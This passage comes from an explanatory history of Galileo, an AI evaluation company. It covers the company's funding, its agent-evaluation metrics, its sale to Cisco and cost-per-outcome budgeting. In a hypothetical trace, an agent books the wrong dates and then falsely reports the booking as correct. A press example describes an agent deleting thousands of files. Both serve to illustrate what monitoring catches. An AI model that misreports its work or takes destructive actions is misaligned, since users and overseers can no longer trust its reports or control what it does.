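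Chatterji didn't say which metric or which data the 85% came from. The only correlation with human scores in the ChainPoll paper is 0.43, on summaries of news articles. Friel and Sanyal considered those summaries a poor test because much weaker models had written them. The result therefore doesn't disprove his figure, but nothing in the papers supports it. He may have meant that the metric and people agreed on 85% of answers. That would be less impressive than it seems if most of the answers were good, because a program that approved every answer would also agree with people most of the time.

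Chatterji advised customers to add their own measures to the metrics and to have experts read 50 to 100 of the suspicious answers, far fewer than his teams had worked through in spreadsheets at Google.

### Three products and a ranking

By May 2024, GenAI Studio had three main parts, which Chatterji described to Cerebral Valley. Developers used Evaluate to compare models, prompts and search methods while building an application. Observe measured the application's answers once it was in use and sent alerts. Protect, a guardrail launched that month, blocked or changed harmful input or output before it took effect. It could replace an answer with a refusal, remove personal details or trigger another action, such as suspending a user trying to manipulate the chatbot.

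Galileo also published the Hallucination Index, a ranking of language models by how well they avoided hallucinations. Chatterji used the 2023 edition to argue that Meta's cheaper Llama models weren't far behind OpenAI's.

### The Series B round

On 15 October 2024, Galileo announced a $45 million funding round led by Scale Venture Partners, where Basta and Vitus worked. Vitus joined the board, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI observability firm Galileo raises $45M to improve AI model accuracy* (2024). The round brought Galileo's total funding, including the two earlier rounds, to about $68 million. Chatterji said the money would go towards engineering and new products. He argued for Luna on the grounds that human reviewers and LLM judges were both too slow and expensive.

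The new investors included the venture arms of Citi, American Express, ServiceNow, Databricks and the security company SentinelOne, all companies that might also buy the product or sell it alongside their own. Carbonara and colleagues at Citi Ventures write that accurate and secure generative AI is central to Citi's strategy, though they don't say that the bank uses Galileo. Such investors know what a large company needs, but they also have a stake in praising the supplier. Premji Invest also put in money, as did Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, and Ankit Sobti, the chief technology officer of Postman.

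Chatterji, Sheth and Sanyal wrote in *Announcing our Series B, Evaluation Intelligence Platform* that revenue had grown 834% since the start of 2024 and that the number of large corporate customers had quadrupled. They named Twilio, Comcast and HP among their customers and partners, and said that six of the 50 largest American companies had signed up.

Growth of 834% means revenue was 9.34 times as high as before, but the founders didn't give the starting figure. Revenue could have gone from $100,000 to $934,000, or from $2 million to $18.7 million. They also applied the same percentage to annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions over a full year and can rise much faster than the revenue a company has earned. Earlier in 2024, Chatterji had told Cerebral Valley that annual recurring revenue was tripling every quarter. Three such quarters would have multiplied it by 27,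 so either growth had slowed or he was counting differently.

If the founders' figures are both right, the average large customer was paying roughly twice as much as at the start of the year. Companies may have been moving from trials to regular use, but a few big contracts could also explain the increase. The founders didn't disclose how many customers renewed or whether the company made a profit.

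## Evaluating agents and the sale to Cisco, 2025 to 2026

By 2025, Galileo's customers were building agents, AI systems that choose and carry out the steps of a task, such as calling other software. In *Can Your AI Strategy Be Future Proof?*, a 2025 interview on the podcast Dev Interrupted, Chatterji said that people at Booking.com began talking about booking hotel rooms in ordinary language after OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf.

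In older software, a programmer decides in advance which function runs and when, whereas an agent's developer gives a language model a set of functions, called tools, and lets the model choose among them. Chatterji thought this was the biggest advance, because users could ask for a result without anyone writing out the steps. But it also added ways to fail, because an agent can pick the wrong tool or give the right one the wrong inputs. It can also plan badly, leave the task unfinished or take unnecessary steps.

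### One hotel booking

Suppose a traveller types: "Book me a room in Lisbon from 14 to 16 May, under £150 a night, with free cancellation." The agent has one tool for finding hotels, one for looking up a room's terms and one for booking. The record of its steps, called a trace, might look like this:

| Step | What the agent does | What an evaluation records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans to search, check the terms and then book | Good plan that covers every condition |
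| 2 | Searches for Lisbon, 14 to 16 May, under £150 | Right tool, called correctly |
| 3 | Runs the same search again | Needless call |
| 4 | Looks up a room and finds that it costs £140 with free cancellation | Right tool, called correctly |
| 5 | Books the room from 14 to 17 May | Right tool, wrong departure date |
| 6 | Tells the traveller the room is booked for 14 to 16 May | Task not completed, and the message is false |

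The final message is what the traveller hoped to read, so an evaluation of that message alone would pass it, and the traveller would learn about the third night from the bill.

Ordinary code can do some of these checks, such as comparing the dates in the request with those in the booking, but others need judgement. If the traveller had asked for "somewhere quiet", there would be no correct answer on file to compare with the agent's choice. Chatterji raised the same difficulty in the interview when he asked, "What do you mean by complete the task?"

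Small error rates also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has an 81% chance of completing four steps without a mistake, but only a 36% chance of completing twenty. Agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the share of tasks that succeed may be higher. But a developer who knows only how many tasks succeeded can't tell which step to fix.

Galileo first let developers write their own metrics for agents. Chatterji said they struggled because even checking an agent's planning required writing a complex prompt and choosing a model to run it. The company therefore supplied ready-made metrics, with an explanation of each failure and advice on which part of the agent to fix first. He thought displaying the trace was easy and that any competitor could copy it. He still talked about tenfold gains, but now as a goal, with customers building 10x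 better applications 10x faster.

Chatterji compared supervising an agent to managing a new salesperson. The manager sets a target, checks how the person is working and discovers unforeseen problems. With an agent, the developer turns each new problem into another check and adds the failed case to a test set. He advised companies to start with one or two uses and release them to 1%, then 5%, then 10% of users.

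### Eval engineering

Chatterji later called this routine "eval engineering". In *Explaining Eval Engineering*, an episode of the podcast Chain of Thought, he argued that companies should maintain their evaluations like the rest of their software instead of writing them once. He said that general-purpose LLM judges, which grade every company's output by the same standards, stop improving at about 90% accuracy unless a company's own experts keep correcting them.

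Suppose a travel company's judge passes any booking with free cancellation. The travel manager reads a sample of the verdicts and rejects the bookings where the free period ends a month before arrival. An engineer adds this rule and a few corrected examples to the judge's instructions, then tests the new version on other bookings the manager has graded. The manager has to repeat the review from time to time, because hotels change their terms and developers change the agent.

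A judge that is right 90% of the time can still produce mostly false alarms. If 50 out of 1,000 bookings are wrong and the judge is 90% accurate on both good and bad ones, it will catch 45 of the bad bookings but also flag 95 good ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be false alarms. At 95% accuracy, half of them will be.

The episode's published summary gives no data for the 90% figure and doesn't specify the judges or tasks. It also gives no source for the claim that AI engineers already spend 60 to 70% of their time on evaluations. Chatterji predicted that "eval engineer" would become as common a job as "prompt engineer" once was. Galileo offered a course in eval engineering and sold software for it.

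Kovács and Recski's comparison of hallucination detectors offers some independent support for his remedy, because their small model, trained on human labels, did better than GPT-4 Turbo used as a general judge. But the study doesn't show that judges stop improving at 90% accuracy, since it tested an older judge on one task and measured F1 instead.

A single limit is unlikely to apply to all tasks. A judge can look accurate simply because most of the answers are good, as in Galileo's test of Luna-2. Experts also disagree, and if two of them give different verdicts on one booking in ten, a judge that always matches the first will match the second only 90% of the time. The advice to collect expert corrections is therefore more convincing than the figure.

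### The sale

Before joining Cisco, Galileo developed AGNTCY with Cisco's Outshift group and LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. AGNTCY is an open-source project meant to help agents from different companies work together. Sheth told Outshift by Cisco that each agent reported its steps in its own way. A company therefore had trouble following a task that passed from one supplier's customer support agent to another's sales agent. Galileo contributed to common metrics and a format for traces that agents could share. The project later moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software.

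On 11 March 2026, *Meet Agent Control* (Sheth, 2026) introduced open-source software that lets a company set rules for all its agents in one place and block forbidden actions. Its checks can include those from Cisco's security product AI Defense. In *Announcing Agent Control*, Sheth also warned that larger companies had bought three leading open-source guardrail projects within a year. This left fewer options for customers who didn't want to depend on one supplier.

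Less than a month later, on 9 April, Cisco announced that it intended to buy Galileo. In March 2024 it had bought Splunk, which sells software for searching and analysing the records that computer systems produce. Splunk already had a tool for monitoring agents. Cisco argued that customers needed to know more than an agent's speed and error rate, and that Galileo could measure the quality of the agent's output. In *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability*, Pariseau connects the deal with a wider overlap between observability, security and governance.

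The sale closed on 22 May 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Taming Rogue AI Agents with Observability-Driven Evaluation*. Cisco (2026) confirms in its August results that the sale closed during the quarter that ended on 25 July, but doesn't give the day.

CRN's *Cisco To Snap Up AI Observability Startup Galileo Technologies* reported that Cisco didn't disclose the price when it announced the deal, and Cisco's August results don't include it either. Cisco spent $470 million on acquisitions in the quarter, after subtracting the cash that the acquired companies held and any proceeds from businesses it sold, but this total also covers Astrix, a security company.

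The price Cisco paid for Galileo remains private, so the public can't tell how well investors did on the about $68 million the founders had raised. Investors valued Braintrust, a rival seller of evaluation software, at $800 million in February 2026, but Cisco may have paid much more or much less than that.

Galileo joined Cisco's observability business, which brought in $275 million in the quarter that ended in July, or 1.6% of Cisco's revenue. Sales of observability products grew by 6% over the year, compared with 28% for networking products.

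### Splunk Agent Observability

Splunk now sells Galileo's product as Splunk Agent Observability. In *Splunk Observability + Galileo*, Lin emphasises its ready-made evaluations, guardrails that act in under 200 milliseconds, and the low cost of running Luna-2 continuously. Galileo offered all of these before the sale.

In September 2026, Cisco added Tokenomics, which tracks what a company spends on tokens, both for its own agents and for its employees' use of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Gibson (2026), in *Cisco enhances Splunk to deliver trusted AI at scale*, reports that Tokenomics will also forecast spending. Cisco had first announced Agent Observability for customers' own data centres, and in September also made it available through its cloud services.

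Dubie (2026), in *Cisco brings Splunk AI on premises, expands agent observability, monitors token costs*, describes an example from Cisco's press briefing in which an agent deletes thousands of files and the company using it must find out whether the agent malfunctioned or an attacker took control of it. A trace can show which tool deleted the files and what led up to the call, but the company may need security records to explain why the agent deleted them.

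In November 2026, Splunk still described Chatterji as a product leader at Cisco. Its biography doesn't name the products he is responsible for.

### Budgeting for outcomes

At Cisco, Chatterji has written about the cost of AI as well as its quality. In his 2026 article *Stop Budgeting for Tokens. Start Budgeting for Outcomes*, he argues that companies are wrong to plan around the price of a token. He writes that this price has fallen more than tenfold since 2023 while total spending has kept rising, largely because of agents. A simple chatbot question uses a few hundred tokens, but an agent may make 10 to 20 calls to a model for each request.

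He recommends that companies work out what they pay for each success:

Cost per successful outcome = cost per attempt / success rate

Suppose an agent costs $1 per customer request and resolves half of all requests. Each resolved request costs $1 / 0.5 = $2. A better model that costs $1.50 per request and resolves 90% brings this down to about $1.67, so the more expensive model is the better buy.

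Chatterji's example is wrong. He writes that if a conversation costs $2 and the target is $1 per resolved request, the success rate must be above 50%. His formula gives a cost of $4 per resolved request at a 50% success rate, and $2 even if the agent never fails. He probably swapped the two prices.

He suggests reducing costs by storing text that the company sends to a model repeatedly, and by giving easy tasks to cheaper models. He cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, in which the second method cut costs by 85% on one test, 45% on another and 35% on a third, while keeping 95% of GPT-4's performance. He also describes an unnamed company that moved 60% of its tasks to cheaper models and cut a monthly bill of $200,000 by 42%.

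A company has to decide what counts as a success before it can calculate the cost of one, so his argument is also a case for buying evaluation software. Comparing agents by cost per success also makes evaluation errors more expensive. If a lenient judge counted 80% of the first agent's requests as resolved instead of the true 50%, the company would think it was paying $1.25 per success. The better model would cost at least $1.50 per success even with a perfect score, so the company would keep the worse one.
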